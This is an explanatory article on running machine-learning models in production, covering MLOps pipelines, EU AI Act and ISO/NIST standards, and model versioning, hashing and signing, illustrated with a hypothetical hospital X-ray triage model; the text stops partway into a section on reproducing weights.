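# Standards for Running Machine-Learning Models in Production, and What They Cover for Safety

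## How a machine-learning model is run in production

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function whose behaviour comes from data. A training program adjusts the function's numerical settings, called weights, until the outputs fit a large set of examples well enough. Many models are never used outside the experiment that produced them. A production model is one whose outputs people use in real work, such as a bank's fraud filter or a hospital's scan sorter. Machine learning operations, or MLOps, is the set of practices and tools for building, releasing, monitoring and updating production models.

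The model is usually a small part of what an organisation has to keep running. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026), a review of 94 academic and practitioner sources, distinguishes the model from the machine-learning system around it: the data pipelines, the computers that serve the model, the application that uses its outputs and the people who act on them.

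### From DevOps to MLOps

In the 2000s, many companies had one team that wrote software and another that ran it, and the two had delays and conflicting goals between them. The DevOps movement, whose name blends "development" and "operations", aimed to join them. The textbook chapter *ML Operations* dates the word to 2009, when the consultant Patrick Debois organised the first DevOpsDays conference in Ghent. The central technique of DevOps is an automatic pipeline for continuous integration and continuous delivery (CI/CD). When a programmer submits a change, the pipeline builds the program, runs the tests and, if they pass, prepares or releases the result.

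Machine learning strained this arrangement. In the best-known early account, *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2015) at Google observed that teams could build a learning system quickly and cheaply, but that maintaining it was expensive. They borrowed "technical debt", Ward Cunningham's 1992 metaphor for the extra work that moving fast creates later, and located much of the debt outside the learning code. They estimated that this code might make up 5% of a mature system, and that the other 95% might be "glue" that moves data in and out of it. The paper is now dated. It reports engineers' experience, not experiments, and predates tools such as DVC, a version-control program for data that appeared in 2017.

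The word MLOps came into use around 2018, and people still use it loosely. *A Multivocal Review of MLOps Practices, Challenges and Open Issues* (2024) sorts the published definitions into eight types, from pipeline automation to workplace culture.

### The X-ray example

A hypothetical company supplies an X-ray triage model to 200 hospitals. The model scores each new scan, and when the score passes a threshold, the hospital's software moves the scan to the front of the radiologists' queue. Together the hospitals take 1,000,000 scans a year, about 5,000 each. Of the 1,000,000 scans, 50,000 (5%) are urgent. The model misses 2% of the urgent scans, which leaves 1,000 a year in the ordinary queue, or five at an average hospital. A radiologist still reads every scan, so when the model misses an urgent one, the patient waits longer.

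The company is fictional, but such products are common. Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices*, count more than 87 AI triage devices cleared by their employer, the US Food and Drug Administration. In a British trial, Woznitza, Smith and colleagues (2026) switched AI prioritisation on or off at random by day, across 93,326 chest X-rays in five National Health Service (NHS) trusts (*AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*). With prioritisation on, the median wait for a radiology report fell from 47 hours to 34.1. The median wait for a follow-up CT scan stayed at 53 days, and the time to a lung cancer diagnosis barely changed (44 days against 46, a difference well within chance). Woznitza and colleagues suspect that the hospitals lacked the capacity to report X-rays immediately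 and arrange the next tests.

### From data to retraining

*Machine Learning Operations (MLOps)* (Kreuzberger, Kühl and Hirschl, 2023) describes a general pipeline based on 27 articles, a review of software tools and eight interviews with practitioners. The pipeline fits the X-ray company well enough, but has a few gaps that matter more in a hospital than in online advertising.

First, a business stakeholder, typically a product owner, sets a goal, and a data scientist turns it into a learning problem, in this case sorting scans into urgent and routine. A data engineer collects old scans from hospital archives and writes the rules for cleaning and converting them. Each scan also needs a label giving the right answer for training, which for X-rays has to come from a radiologist. The company stores scans, labels and conversion rules in numbered versions so that anyone who later asks why a model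 behaves as it does can check what went into it.

To train a model, the data scientist splits the data into a training set and a test set, tries different algorithms and settings, and stops when the results look good. A metadata store records the date, duration, settings and scores of every training run. It also records the model's lineage, which is the versions of the data and code that produced it.

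Testing covers both the program and the model. Software tests check that the code loads a scan and returns a score, and an evaluation checks how often the score is right on scans that the training program never used. The pipeline does both automatically, but somebody has to choose the pass mark. For a triage model that is a medical choice, because a lower threshold means fewer missed urgent scans but more false alarms in the priority queue. The seven roles that Kreuzberger and colleagues describe do not include a clinician.

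A model that passes goes into the model registry, a central store that holds the model file with its configuration, lineage, version number and a status such as "staging" or "production". Release begins when the status changes from staging to production. An operations or machine-learning engineer then takes over, and the pipeline deploys the model to the computers that serve the hospitals. The published architecture doesn't specify whose role it is to change the status. The X-ray company has to give a specific person that authority, because the change exposes patients in 200 hospitals to a new model, though an online retailer can perhaps leave the role undefined. To reduce the risk, the company can start with a canary release, which gives the new version a small share of live scans, and can be ready to roll back to the earlier version.

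Once the model is live, monitoring software records its response times, its outputs and, where someone can supply the right answers, its accuracy. Teams vary in what they record. In *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2025) ran seven focus groups with 37 practitioners, mostly in banking, financial technology and e-commerce. Participants in six of the seven sessions captured summary figures on the model's predictions, but those in only four captured figures on what happened afterwards.

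Retraining runs much of the same pipeline again on newer data. A monitoring alert, a calendar date or the arrival of fresh data can trigger it. The process can in principle run without human involvement, but in practice people stay involved. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) cites an interview study in which practitioners routinely monitored their models, escalated problems to humans and reverted bad releases. Naveed and colleagues likewise found that software does most of the observing and alerting, while people still do much of the investigating and responding.

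### Why ordinary software operations are not enough

A model's accuracy can change even when no one changes the model, because the world has changed. Engineers call this drift. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) describes a trial deployment of Google's mammography system at 12 sites, where the data had shifted enough that the system needed a new decision threshold. A model's performance can also depend on the equipment that produces its data. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* (2026) compares one algorithm on three devices. When the researchers set a separate threshold for each device, the number of flagged mammograms fell by nearly a third.

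Changes inside the system are just as hard to contain. Sculley and colleagues named this the CACE principle, "Changing Anything Changes Everything." A model blends its inputs, so altering one can alter the influence of all the rest. If the X-ray company changes how it adjusts image contrast, scores may change even for scans that did not have low contrast.

The usual dashboards track uptime, response time and error counts, so they do not catch any of this. A model can look perfect on all three while its answers get worse. A broken triage model that labelled every scan "routine" would still respond promptly and in the right format. It would be right 95% of the time, because 95% of scans are routine, but it would miss all 50,000 urgent ones. Leest and colleagues call such failures silent, and note that teams often don't get the right answers soon enough to confirm a decline. In the NHS trial,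 for example, half the lung cancer diagnoses came more than six weeks after the X-ray.

Machine learning also makes it difficult to trace each written requirement to the code that fulfils it and the test that checks it, as safety engineers like to do. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report from the US National Academies, points out that an ordinary component has a written functional specification, whereas the specification of a learned component is its training examples, which are always incomplete. Suppose the requirement is that the X-ray system flags a collapsed lung. All the model's weights together produce the score, and no line of code deals with collapsed lungs. As Sculley and colleagues observed, people need machine learning exactly where they cannot express the behaviour they want as software logic. Tracing still works for the code around the model,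 such as the lines that compare the score with the threshold and reorder the queue.

### Standards and standard operating procedures

Models are retrained repeatedly, and by different people, so organisations write down the steps as standard operating procedures. ICH, the international council that issues guidelines for drug trials, defines these in its *Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* (2026) as "detailed, documented instructions to achieve uniformity of the performance of a specific activity". They differ from standards, which a recognised body agrees for many organisations to use. A standard contains requirements ("shall") or recommendations ("should") that usually leave open who carries out each step. The ICH glossary likewise defines Good Clinical Practice as a standard, and lists operating procedures separately among the things a trial has to follow.

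A standard might require the X-ray company to control every change to a released model and record each test. The company's retraining procedure would be far more specific. The engineer on duty starts it on the first Monday of each quarter, or whenever the weekly share of flagged scans changes by more than a fifth. The engineer freezes a copy of the new data, retrains the model with the existing settings, and runs the old and new versions on the same 20,000 test scans. If the new version misses more of the urgent scans than the old one, the engineer stops and informs the clinical lead. Otherwise, the clinical lead reviews the results and approves or refuses the release.

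Another company could meet the same standard with a quite different procedure. Staff at this company could also follow its procedure exactly and still breach the standard, because the procedure has no step for filing the test results. Even if the company added that step and met the standard in full, it could still release a worse model if all 20,000 test scans came from one university hospital and the new errors affected patients at rural hospitals. The National Academies describe this mismatch between test data and patients as a frequent problem in medical imaging.

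A document's title is a poor guide to its type. An in-house document titled "Model Retraining Standard" is an operating procedure if it sets out the steps for the company's own staff. A retraining script is harder to classify. It makes retraining uniform, but it has no guidance for an engineer whose results look odd, so it can replace only part of the procedure.

### What could harm a patient

The most obvious harm is a missed urgent scan. In the NHS trial, the AI rated the X-rays as normal in 55 of the 558 lung cancer cases. Radiologists rated 22 of those as abnormal, and these patients were diagnosed after a median of 50 days. The median was 177 days for the other 33, which radiologists also rated as normal, compared with 38 days for cases that both rated as abnormal. Some of this difference is probably due to tumours that did not yet show on an X-ray, which no triage model could have caught.

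Prioritising some scans can also do harm, because it delays others. Mastrianni and colleagues modelled brain-imaging queues and found that triage devices shortened the wait for patients with the conditions they target but could substantially delay patients with other urgent conditions. Their model has a single radiologist, which makes both effects largest. In the X-ray example, if the model also flags 10% of the 950,000 non-urgent scans, the priority queue receives 144,000 scans a year, of which 95,000 are false alarms. The 1,000 urgent scans that the model misses wait behind the priority queue, on average longer than they would have waited without the model.

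The wrong version at one site is harder to spot. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (2026) notes that commercial mammography models receive regular software updates. An update can fail. Suppose one of the 200 hospitals stays on an old version that misses 10% of its 250 urgent scans a year, so that it misses 25 instead of five. The total missed across all the hospitals rises from 1,000 to 1,020 and the miss rate from 2% to 2.04%, a change that nobody looking at the overall figure would notice.

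Four terms help distinguish these concerns. Quality is how well the model does its job, such as flagging 98% of urgent scans. Reliability is whether the system keeps doing that job without outages or lapses. Security is protection against deliberate harm, such as an intruder replacing the model file. Safety is whether the risk of harm to patients, from any cause, is acceptably low.

Safety depends on the hospital as much as on the model. On days without prioritisation in the NHS trial, a quarter of reports took 99 hours or more. An urgent scan that the model missed there could go unread for four days, while in a hospital that reads every scan within the hour, the same miss would delay the reading by minutes. A safety case, the structured argument that a system is acceptably safe, therefore has to specify the hospital setting as well as the model's use.

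## Which standards exist and what force they have

Most documents on running machine-learning models are not legally binding. A few are laws, and one gives companies that follow it a legal advantage. The rest apply to a company only if it commits to following them or if a customer or regulator requires it to.

### From law to company practice

Law binds a company whether or not the company agrees to it. The main example for AI is the EU's AI Act of 2024, which puts its heaviest duties on the providers of "high-risk" systems. A provider develops a system, or has someone develop it, and markets it under its own name. The X-ray company would be a provider, and the hospitals would be "deployers", with lighter duties. Articles 9 to 15 set requirements for the system, such as risk management, data quality, human oversight and accuracy. Article 17 requires the provider to have a quality management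 system, meaning the policies, roles and procedures it uses to make sure its products meet their requirements.

A system can be high-risk because of its use, for example in hiring or law enforcement (Annex III of the Act), or because it is part of a product that other EU safety laws regulate (Annex I). The X-ray model would fall under Annex I because EU law treats diagnostic software as a medical device and requires an outside body to assess software of this kind.

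The high-risk duties have not started yet. They were originally due in August 2026 and August 2027, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI", postponed them, partly because the supporting standards were late. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products such as the X-ray model, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026.

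Those supporting standards are harmonised standards. Since 1985, EU product laws have set general requirements and left the technical detail to standards bodies. The European Commission described the procedure in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman. The Commission requests a standard from one of three recognised European bodies (CEN, CENELEC and ETSI), checks the result, and cites it in the Official Journal if it is good enough. A company that follows the cited standard then has a "presumption of conformity", meaning it is presumed to meet the legal duties the standard covers.

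A company can comply without following a harmonised standard, but it then has to show that its own method is adequate. If the company has the presumption of conformity, public authorities have to disprove conformity, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on AI standards. For example, if the X-ray company kept its records as the cited standard requires, an inspector who thinks its record-keeping breaches Article 17 has to show why. The company can lose this protection if the European Parliament or a member state objects to the standard and the Commission restricts or withdraws the citation.

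International standards have no such legal effect. National standards bodies agree on them through ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, and IEC, its counterpart for electrical technology. The standards bind a company mainly through contracts, for instance when a hospital requires conformity in a purchase contract. ISO and IEC also publish technical specifications, which can contain requirements but are provisional, and technical reports, which only provide information. ISO/IEC TR 5469, on functional safety and AI, is a technical report, so a company cannot strictly conform to it.

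In supervisory guidance, a regulator tells the firms it oversees what its inspectors will look for. SR 26-2, the US Federal Reserve's guidance to banks on model risk, is an example. Codes of practice bind those who sign them. Voluntary frameworks are not binding, and company practice is what a firm chooses to publish about its methods.

This order reflects formal force, and practical weight can differ. A US bank will probably care more about SR 26-2 than about any ISO standard, because its examiners use that guidance and can ask why the bank departs from it.

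The table gives the position on 5 December 2026.

| Document | Issuer and date | Status | Whom it binds | Certification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act | European Union, 2024, amended 2026 | In force; high-risk duties start in December 2027 and August 2028 | Providers, deployers and others on the EU market | Outside bodies assess some high-risk systems |
| EN 18286:2026 | CEN and CENELEC, July 2026 | Cited in the Official Journal since October 2026 | Nobody directly; gives a presumption of conformity | Not needed for the presumption |
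| ISO/IEC 42001:2023 | ISO and IEC, December 2023 | Published | Nobody, unless a contract requires it | Yes, by independent certification bodies |
| ISO/IEC 5338:2023 | ISO and IEC, December 2023 | Published | Nobody, unless a contract requires it | No common scheme |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469:2024 | ISO and IEC, January 2024 | Published, for information | Nobody | No |
| SR 26-2 | US Federal Reserve, 2026 | Supervisory guidance | No legal duty, but bank examiners use it | No |
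| General-purpose AI Code of Practice | Experts convened by the European Commission, July 2025 | In use | Model providers that sign it | No |
| AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 | US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), January 2023 | Published, voluntary | Nobody | No |
| MLOps maturity models | Google and Microsoft | Web guides that the companies revise | Nobody | No |

Of these, only the two companies' guides have machine learning operations in their titles. The formal standards cover the same work under older headings, such as life cycle, quality and risk.

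### ISO/IEC 5338: the life cycle

ISO/IEC 5338 is probably the nearest thing to an international standard for the whole of MLOps. It describes the processes an organisation needs over the life of an AI system, from the first idea to retirement. Most of them come from two older engineering standards, ISO/IEC/IEEE 15288 for systems and ISO/IEC/IEEE 12207 for software. The two older standards share 30 processes, including risk management, configuration management, verification and disposal. Each process has a purpose, a list of outcomes, and activities that should lead to those outcomes. ISO/IEC 5338 adds AI-specific content to the older processes where AI makes a difference and leaves the rest unchanged.

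It also adds three processes. Knowledge acquisition means gathering what experts know about the problem. At the X-ray company, this would include asking radiologists which findings make a scan urgent. AI data engineering covers collecting, labelling and preparing the data. Continuous validation means checking that a live model still performs well as its data change.

Because ISO/IEC 5338 relies on older standards, a medical software company probably already has procedures for configuration management and verification that it can extend to the model, without building a separate system for AI. But the standard does not specify how many scans to test on or what miss rate is acceptable.

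### ISO/IEC 42001: the management system

ISO/IEC 42001 applies directly to an organisation and only indirectly to its models. It has the same structure as ISO's other management system standards, including ISO 9001 for quality and ISO/IEC 27001 for information security. Clauses 4 to 10 cover the organisation's context, leadership, planning, support, operation, performance evaluation and improvement.

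The X-ray company's top managers would adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities. Staff would assess the risks, separately assess how the triage model could affect patients and wider society, and then choose controls to address what they found. Annex A offers 38 controls, several of which match steps in the MLOps pipeline: testing the system, planning its deployment, monitoring it and keeping event logs. The company can leave out a control if it records its reasons in a statement of applicability. Internal auditors would check whether all this works, and managers would correct what does not.

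ISO does not issue certificates. Independent certification bodies do the audits, and ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for those bodies. The certificate covers a management system within a stated scope and is not a test of the model. A hospital that sees one in a sales brochure for a triage product should therefore check whether the scope includes that product.

### Why the Commission turned down ISO/IEC 42001

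The European Commission assessed whether ISO/IEC 42001 could also serve as the standard for Article 17 of the AI Act and ruled it unsuitable. Using it would have been convenient, because companies already had certificates and the European standards bodies were running late. In its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission justified the ruling by citing "foundational differences" in the concept of risk and the different purposes of the two management systems.

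The reply does not elaborate, but the two documents define risk differently. In the AI Act, risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. In ISO/IEC 42001, risk is the "effect of uncertainty", which can be good or bad and can concern the organisation's own aims. Under the Act, the risk from the 1,000 missed scans depends on what happens to the patients. Under ISO/IEC 42001, the X-ray company can also count the loss of a hospital contract as a risk, and the company sets the criteria for which risks to accept.

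This reason is perhaps weaker than it sounds, since ISO/IEC 42001 does require a separate assessment of effects on people. The difference in purpose is a stronger reason. An organisation uses ISO/IEC 42001 to pursue an AI policy that it has largely written itself, whereas the purpose of an Article 17 system is to make each high-risk product comply with the law, whatever the provider's policy.

### EN 18286: the standard written for Article 17

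CEN and CENELEC instead wrote a new standard, EN 18286, through JTC 21, their joint committee on AI. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), the draft that went out for comment in October 2025, reflects the change of purpose by defining quality as a "set of characteristics of an object that fulfils regulatory requirements". A note adds that this differs from ISO 9001, where quality includes what customers expect. If the hospitals want faster scores but the law does not regulate speed, faster scores are not part of quality under this definition.

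The draft has ten clauses. The first three contain the scope, references and definitions, and the other seven hold the substance:

- **Clause 4, quality management system:** the provider identifies the legal requirements that apply, decides which AI systems the quality management system covers, and sets out a strategy for complying.
- **Clause 5, management responsibility:** top managers adopt a quality policy and assign roles and authority.
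- **Clause 6, planning:** the provider sets measurable quality objectives and deals with risks to the management system itself.
- **Clause 7, support:** this covers resources, staff competence and communication.
- **Clause 8, product realisation:** this runs from risk and design through testing and data management to product documentation.
- **Clause 9, operation and control:** this covers deployment, suppliers, changes, monitoring after release, serious incidents and failures to meet requirements.
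- **Clause 10, performance evaluation:** the provider reviews the system at planned intervals, and again if an incident investigation finds it inadequate.

Much of this will be familiar to a company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. An annex to the draft maps its clauses to those of ISO/IEC 42001, and the requirements for documenting failures are identical. But the strategy for regulatory compliance has no counterpart in ISO/IEC 42001. The draft also allows a provider to add the new requirements to an existing management system. The X-ray company would most likely add them to its system under ISO 13485, the quality standard for medical devices.

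CEN and CENELEC adopted the final version on 12 July 2026, according to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert. The Commission cited it through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, and it has applied as a harmonised standard since 14 October. As of October, it is the only harmonised standard for the AI Act. CEN and CENELEC had missed the original deadline of April 2025 and an extended one of August 2025.

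EN 18286 has a much narrower legal effect than CEN-CENELEC suggested in *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, the announcement of its publication, which said the standard "changes everything". Annex ZA of a harmonised standard lists the legal provisions for which the standard gives a presumption of conformity. The draft of EN 18286 listed the first sentence of Article 11(1), on preparing technical documentation and keeping it up to date; Article 17(1)(a) to (m); and Article 72, on monitoring after release. The final version omits Article 72. A provider that follows EN 18286 can therefore presume that it has the monitoring procedures Article 17 requires, but has to show separately that it meets Article 72.

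The annex leaves out nearly all the requirements for the AI system itself. If the X-ray company follows EN 18286 fully, an inspector has to presume that it has a proper procedure for testing the model, but not that the model is accurate enough (Article 15), that its training data are suitable (Article 10) or that radiologists can oversee it effectively (Article 14).

Even within Article 17, the draft annex covers point (g), on risk management, only if the provider also uses a risk management system that complies with Article 9. JTC 21 is writing a standard for that too, but the standard, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), was still a draft out for comment in May 2026. Until the Commission cites a finished version, the X-ray company would have to show by its own means that it complies with Article 9.

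Further standards are due to fill the other gaps in data quality, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. A supporting standard on evaluating computer vision systems would be especially relevant to X-rays. The European Parliament briefing described all of these as still under development in October 2026. The Commission could write its own "common specifications" if the standards prove inadequate, but it told the Ombudsman it had no plans to do so and preferred to fill gaps with guidance.

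For now, EN 18286 mainly helps the X-ray company prepare. The company's Article 17 duties start in August 2028, and by then it will need either the remaining standards or its own evidence for everything those standards would have covered.

### The code of practice for general-purpose models

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, which many companies build into their own products. No harmonised standard exists for these models, and as of October 2026 the Commission had not requested one. Providers can instead use the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter concerns only the most capable models, those the Act classes as posing "systemic risk".

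Most large developers signed the code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. A signatory can use the code to show that it meets its duties. The Commission presents the code as a practical tool comparable to harmonised standards, but the European Parliament briefing points out that only a harmonised standard brings the presumption of conformity.

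The code is also fairly general. Commitment 8, for example, requires a provider to assign four kinds of responsibility for systemic risk: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The provider must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power, and promote a healthy risk culture. It was unclear how a company should divide the four responsibilities among its managers, so the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) is devoted to interpreting this one commitment and ends with a checklist.

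The X-ray model does one narrow task, so the code does not apply to it. If the company added a language model from another supplier to draft radiology reports, the code could apply to that supplier. The X-ray company would still be the provider of the finished product and have all of a provider's duties.

### The NIST framework

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology published the AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework is voluntary and suits any organisation that builds or uses AI. It divides risk management into four functions. "Govern" covers policies and responsibility, "map" covers understanding the system's setting and whom it could harm, "measure" covers testing and tracking the risks, and "manage" covers deciding which risks to treat and how. The functions break down into 72 desired outcomes, including monitoring how the system behaves in production.

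The mapping function suits the X-ray example well because it directs the team to consider patients delayed by false alarms as well as scans the model misses. But the NIST framework lets each organisation decide how much risk to tolerate, and NIST does not certify anyone, so a company's claim to follow the framework is based largely on its own assessment.

Legislators can still give a voluntary document some force. Texas's 2025 AI law protects a company from liability for a violation it discovers through internal review if the company substantially complies with NIST's companion profile for generative AI or another recognised framework.

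### The Google and Microsoft maturity models

A maturity model is a scale on which an organisation can place itself. Google's MLOps guide describes one with three levels. At level 0, data scientists train models by hand and pass them to engineers, who release a new version perhaps a few times a year. At level 1, an automated pipeline retrains the model on new data. At level 2, the company also builds, tests and deploys changes to the pipeline automatically, so its data scientists can try new ideas quickly. People still analyse the data and the model's results by hand.

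Microsoft's scale has five levels, from no MLOps at level 0 to fully automated operations at level 4. A company at level 1 has automated its ordinary software releases but not its machine learning. Level 2 adds automated training, and level 3 adds automated model deployment.

Both scales measure automation, which helps a company release more often with fewer manual errors, but they are a poor guide to how careful the company is. The X-ray company's clinical lead approves every release, which would put it at about level 2 on Microsoft's scale. It could reach level 3 by letting the pipeline release any model that passes its tests, but this would remove the only person with the medical knowledge to question a result, in exchange for faster releases.

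Both companies also sell cloud services that automate these steps, so neither had much reason to describe a level at which a customer should stop automating, though their advice may still be right.

### Who writes the standards, and who may read them

The AI Act, the code of practice, the NIST framework and the two companies' guides are free to read. ISO sells ISO/IEC 5338 and ISO/IEC 42001. EN 18286 is also for sale, although its only purpose is to help companies obey a public law. The Greek standards body put the October 2025 draft online, but the online shop iTeh Standards sells the finished text as a download (*Artificial intelligence*, 2026).

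There may be another way to get EN 18286. In March 2024, in a case brought by the campaign group Public.Resource.Org, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the public interest in free access to the law requires the European Commission to disclose harmonised standards on request. In its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission accepted this for standards it has cited in the Official Journal, because only those have legal effects. By that reasoning, anyone has been able to request EN 18286 from the Commission since October 2026. Working papers are not public, and drafts are public only while they are open for comment.

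The experts who draft the standards are hard to identify. CEN and CENELEC are private organisations, and experts join their joint committee, JTC 21, through national standards bodies. Seven Commission officials observe the work but have no vote and draft no text. The code of conduct forbids participants to reveal who else took part, or those people's employers, when using information from outside the official minutes. Even the Commission sees only which national body appointed each expert.

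Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025 that a few large companies dominated the work. The Commission pointed to a survey that JTC 21 began in March 2025, in which civil society groups, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. The survey is limited evidence because outsiders cannot check the answers against a list of employers, and the complaint was partly about consultants who do not have to disclose their clients. However, someone from Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, chairs the working group responsible for EN 18286, and the consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group. The Commission also argued that industry should be central because writing these standards takes technical knowledge and companies are their main users.

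The law on access to meeting records is unsettled. The Commission maintains that minutes and agendas are not law, and that releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. But in an April 2026 letter to the Commission's president, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho noted that the Court had ruled only on finished standards.

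The European Ombudsman, Anjinho, closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026 with *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). She found no maladministration and accepted that the Commission reviews the substance of the standards before approving them. She also asked the Commission to use the means it has to make the standards bodies more open, and made several other suggestions. An Ombudsman's suggestions are not binding on the Commission.

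## Identifying and tracing a model version

Test results, release approvals and incident reports concern a particular version of a model. If the X-ray company tests one version and a hospital runs another, the results may not hold for that hospital. The company therefore needs a rule for deciding whether two deployed models are the same, and the records to apply it at 200 sites.

### When two models are the same

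Two models could be counted as the same if they have the same weights, which is easy to check because a computer can compare the weight files. But the weights produce nothing without the code that prepares a scan, runs the calculation and compares the score with the threshold, so a stricter rule also requires the same code. The strictest rule requires the whole configuration to be the same, including the settings and every step of data processing, wherever it takes place. Two models could also be counted as the same if they give the same answers on a fixed test set, regardless of what is inside them.

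The company might make a compressed copy of the weights for hospitals with older computers. Quantisation, a common method, stores each weight less precisely, for example in 8 bits instead of 32. This rounding shifts scores slightly, so a scan that scored just above the threshold can fall just below it, even though the copy may give the same results as the original on every test scan. OWASP CycloneDX's *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML-BOM*, a 2026 manual for documenting models, gives each compressed copy its own identifier, even when several copies of one language model are in the same repository.

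Unlike the X-ray model, a language model that drafted radiology reports would have a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the software sends with every request. If the company changed "list every abnormality" to "list the main abnormality", reports could omit findings even though the weights had not changed.

A change can also happen outside the company. Suppose one hospital updates its X-ray machines, and they now sharpen each image before sending it. None of the company's files change, and its test results stay the same because its stored test scans never pass through that hospital's machines.

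With a hosted model, the supplier runs the model on its own computers and customers send it requests over the internet. If the supplier of the report-drafting model replaces the weights but keeps the product name, the X-ray company's records will still show the same name. The company cannot inspect the weights, so the only check it can make by itself is to resend the same test requests and compare the answers.

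The table shows how each rule would classify the model before and after these changes.

| Change | Same weights? | Same weights and code? | Same whole configuration? | Same answers on the company's tests? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compressed copy | No | No | No | Possibly |
| New system prompt | Yes | Yes, if the prompt is in a settings file | No | Probably not |
| New preprocessing at one hospital | Yes | Yes, for the company's own code | No | Yes |
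| Unannounced update of a hosted model | No, but the company cannot see this | No, but the company cannot see this | No, but the company cannot see this | No, if the test is large enough |

The rarer the changed answers are, the larger a test has to be to detect them. If an update changes the answer on one case in 1,000, a test on 500 random cases has a 61% chance of including none of the changed cases (0.999 to the power of 500). With 3,000 cases, the chance falls to 5%. The company also has to compare answers case by case, because two versions of the X-ray model could each miss 20 of 1,000 urgent test scans without any scan being missed by both.

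Tests can also raise false alarms. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026), a study of image generators, cites earlier measurements in which language models' outputs varied under settings that were supposed to be deterministic. A different answer therefore doesn't prove that the supplier changed anything, and the company would need to repeat each request to learn how much the answers normally vary.

Identifying a version by its whole configuration is the best of the four rules for safety, because it is the only one that treats every one of these changes as a new version. Taken literally, though, it would mean that 200 hospitals with different scanners run 200 different versions. The company can handle this with an identifier that combines a release number for everything it supplies with a site record of what differs at each hospital, such as the scanner, image processing and threshold. A new identifier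 does not always mean a new approval, since only some changes count as a "substantial modification" under the AI Act.

### Hashes, registries and data versions

Engineers use a cryptographic hash to check that two files are identical without comparing them directly. A hash is a calculation that turns a file of any size into a short string. SHA-256, a widely used method, produces 64 characters. Changing a single bit of the file gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same string. The X-ray company can calculate the hash of the weights at release, and each hospital's software can do the same before loading the model. If the two strings match, the hospital has the right file.

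A model file's hash can change even when the weights do not, for example when an engineer converts the file to another format. The company then needs a record that the new file was made from the old one.

In a model registry, names such as "release 5" and "production" are labels that staff can move from one file to another. A hospital computer that downloads whichever model is labeled "production" may load a different one tomorrow. The registry should therefore store each file's hash beside its label, and the hospital's software should check the hash. OWASP CycloneDX notes that models often lack the orderly version numbers of ordinary software. In its main example, the version of Alibaba's language model Qwen-7B is a 40-character hash from the model's repository.

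Hashes work for datasets too. A program hashes every scan and label file, lists the results in a manifest, and then hashes the manifest. Changing one label from "urgent" to "routine" changes the hash of the label file, and therefore the hash of the manifest. *Evaluating Tiny Recursive Models Across Training for Code Generation* (2026) describes taking one SHA-256 hash over all the data and the manifest, because the data source had no version numbers. The manifest also records which data is for training and which is for testing, so that others can recover exactly the same division.

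The X-ray company would benefit from giving its labels and images separate version numbers, because radiologists may correct the labels several times while the images stay the same.

### Lineage and signatures

The lineage record of each training run should include the data and code versions, the hash of the new weights, and the hash of any earlier model that the run started from. Together these records form a family tree of models. OWASP CycloneDX calls this ancestry a model's "pedigree" and includes models derived without new training data, for example by compressing the weights or converting the file format.

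The tree is less useful when its entries are inexact. One of the guide's examples is a version of Meta's Llama 3.2 that the company Unsloth adapted. The ancestor entry names Meta's model but gives no version or hash. If Meta had published two revisions and one was faulty, the record would not show which one Unsloth had used.

Hashes and lineage records also do not show who produced a file. An intruder who replaces the weights can replace the published hash as well. Digital signatures address this. In *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) describe a format from the Open Source Security Foundation that works as follows:

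1. A program hashes every file in the model bundle, such as weights and configuration files, and lists the hashes in a manifest.
2. The publisher signs the manifest with a private key.
3. The recipient's software hashes the files again, compares the results with the manifest, and checks the signature with the matching public key.

If an intruder changes a file, its hash no longer matches the manifest. If the intruder rewrites the manifest too, the signature check fails.

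This leaves the private key as the weak point, since anyone who steals it can sign as the company. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* recommends signing without a long-lived key. The training pipeline obtains a certificate tied to its identity and valid just long enough to sign one model. The signature and certificate then go into a transparency log, which the company can check for models an insider has signed in its name.

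Maruseac and colleagues called the format "ready for adoption today", but the reference software, Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (October 2025), is labelled "alpha", which normally means an early version.

A valid signature shows that the files came from the publisher unaltered, but not what data the publisher used. Sharif makes this point in an Internet-Draft, a proposal that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, and adds that the common formats for recording lineage have no cryptographic check on whether it is true. The company could sign its lineage records, but that would only prove who wrote them.

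### Why retraining may not reproduce the weights

A company that loses a model's weights file often cannot recreate it, even with a complete lineage record.

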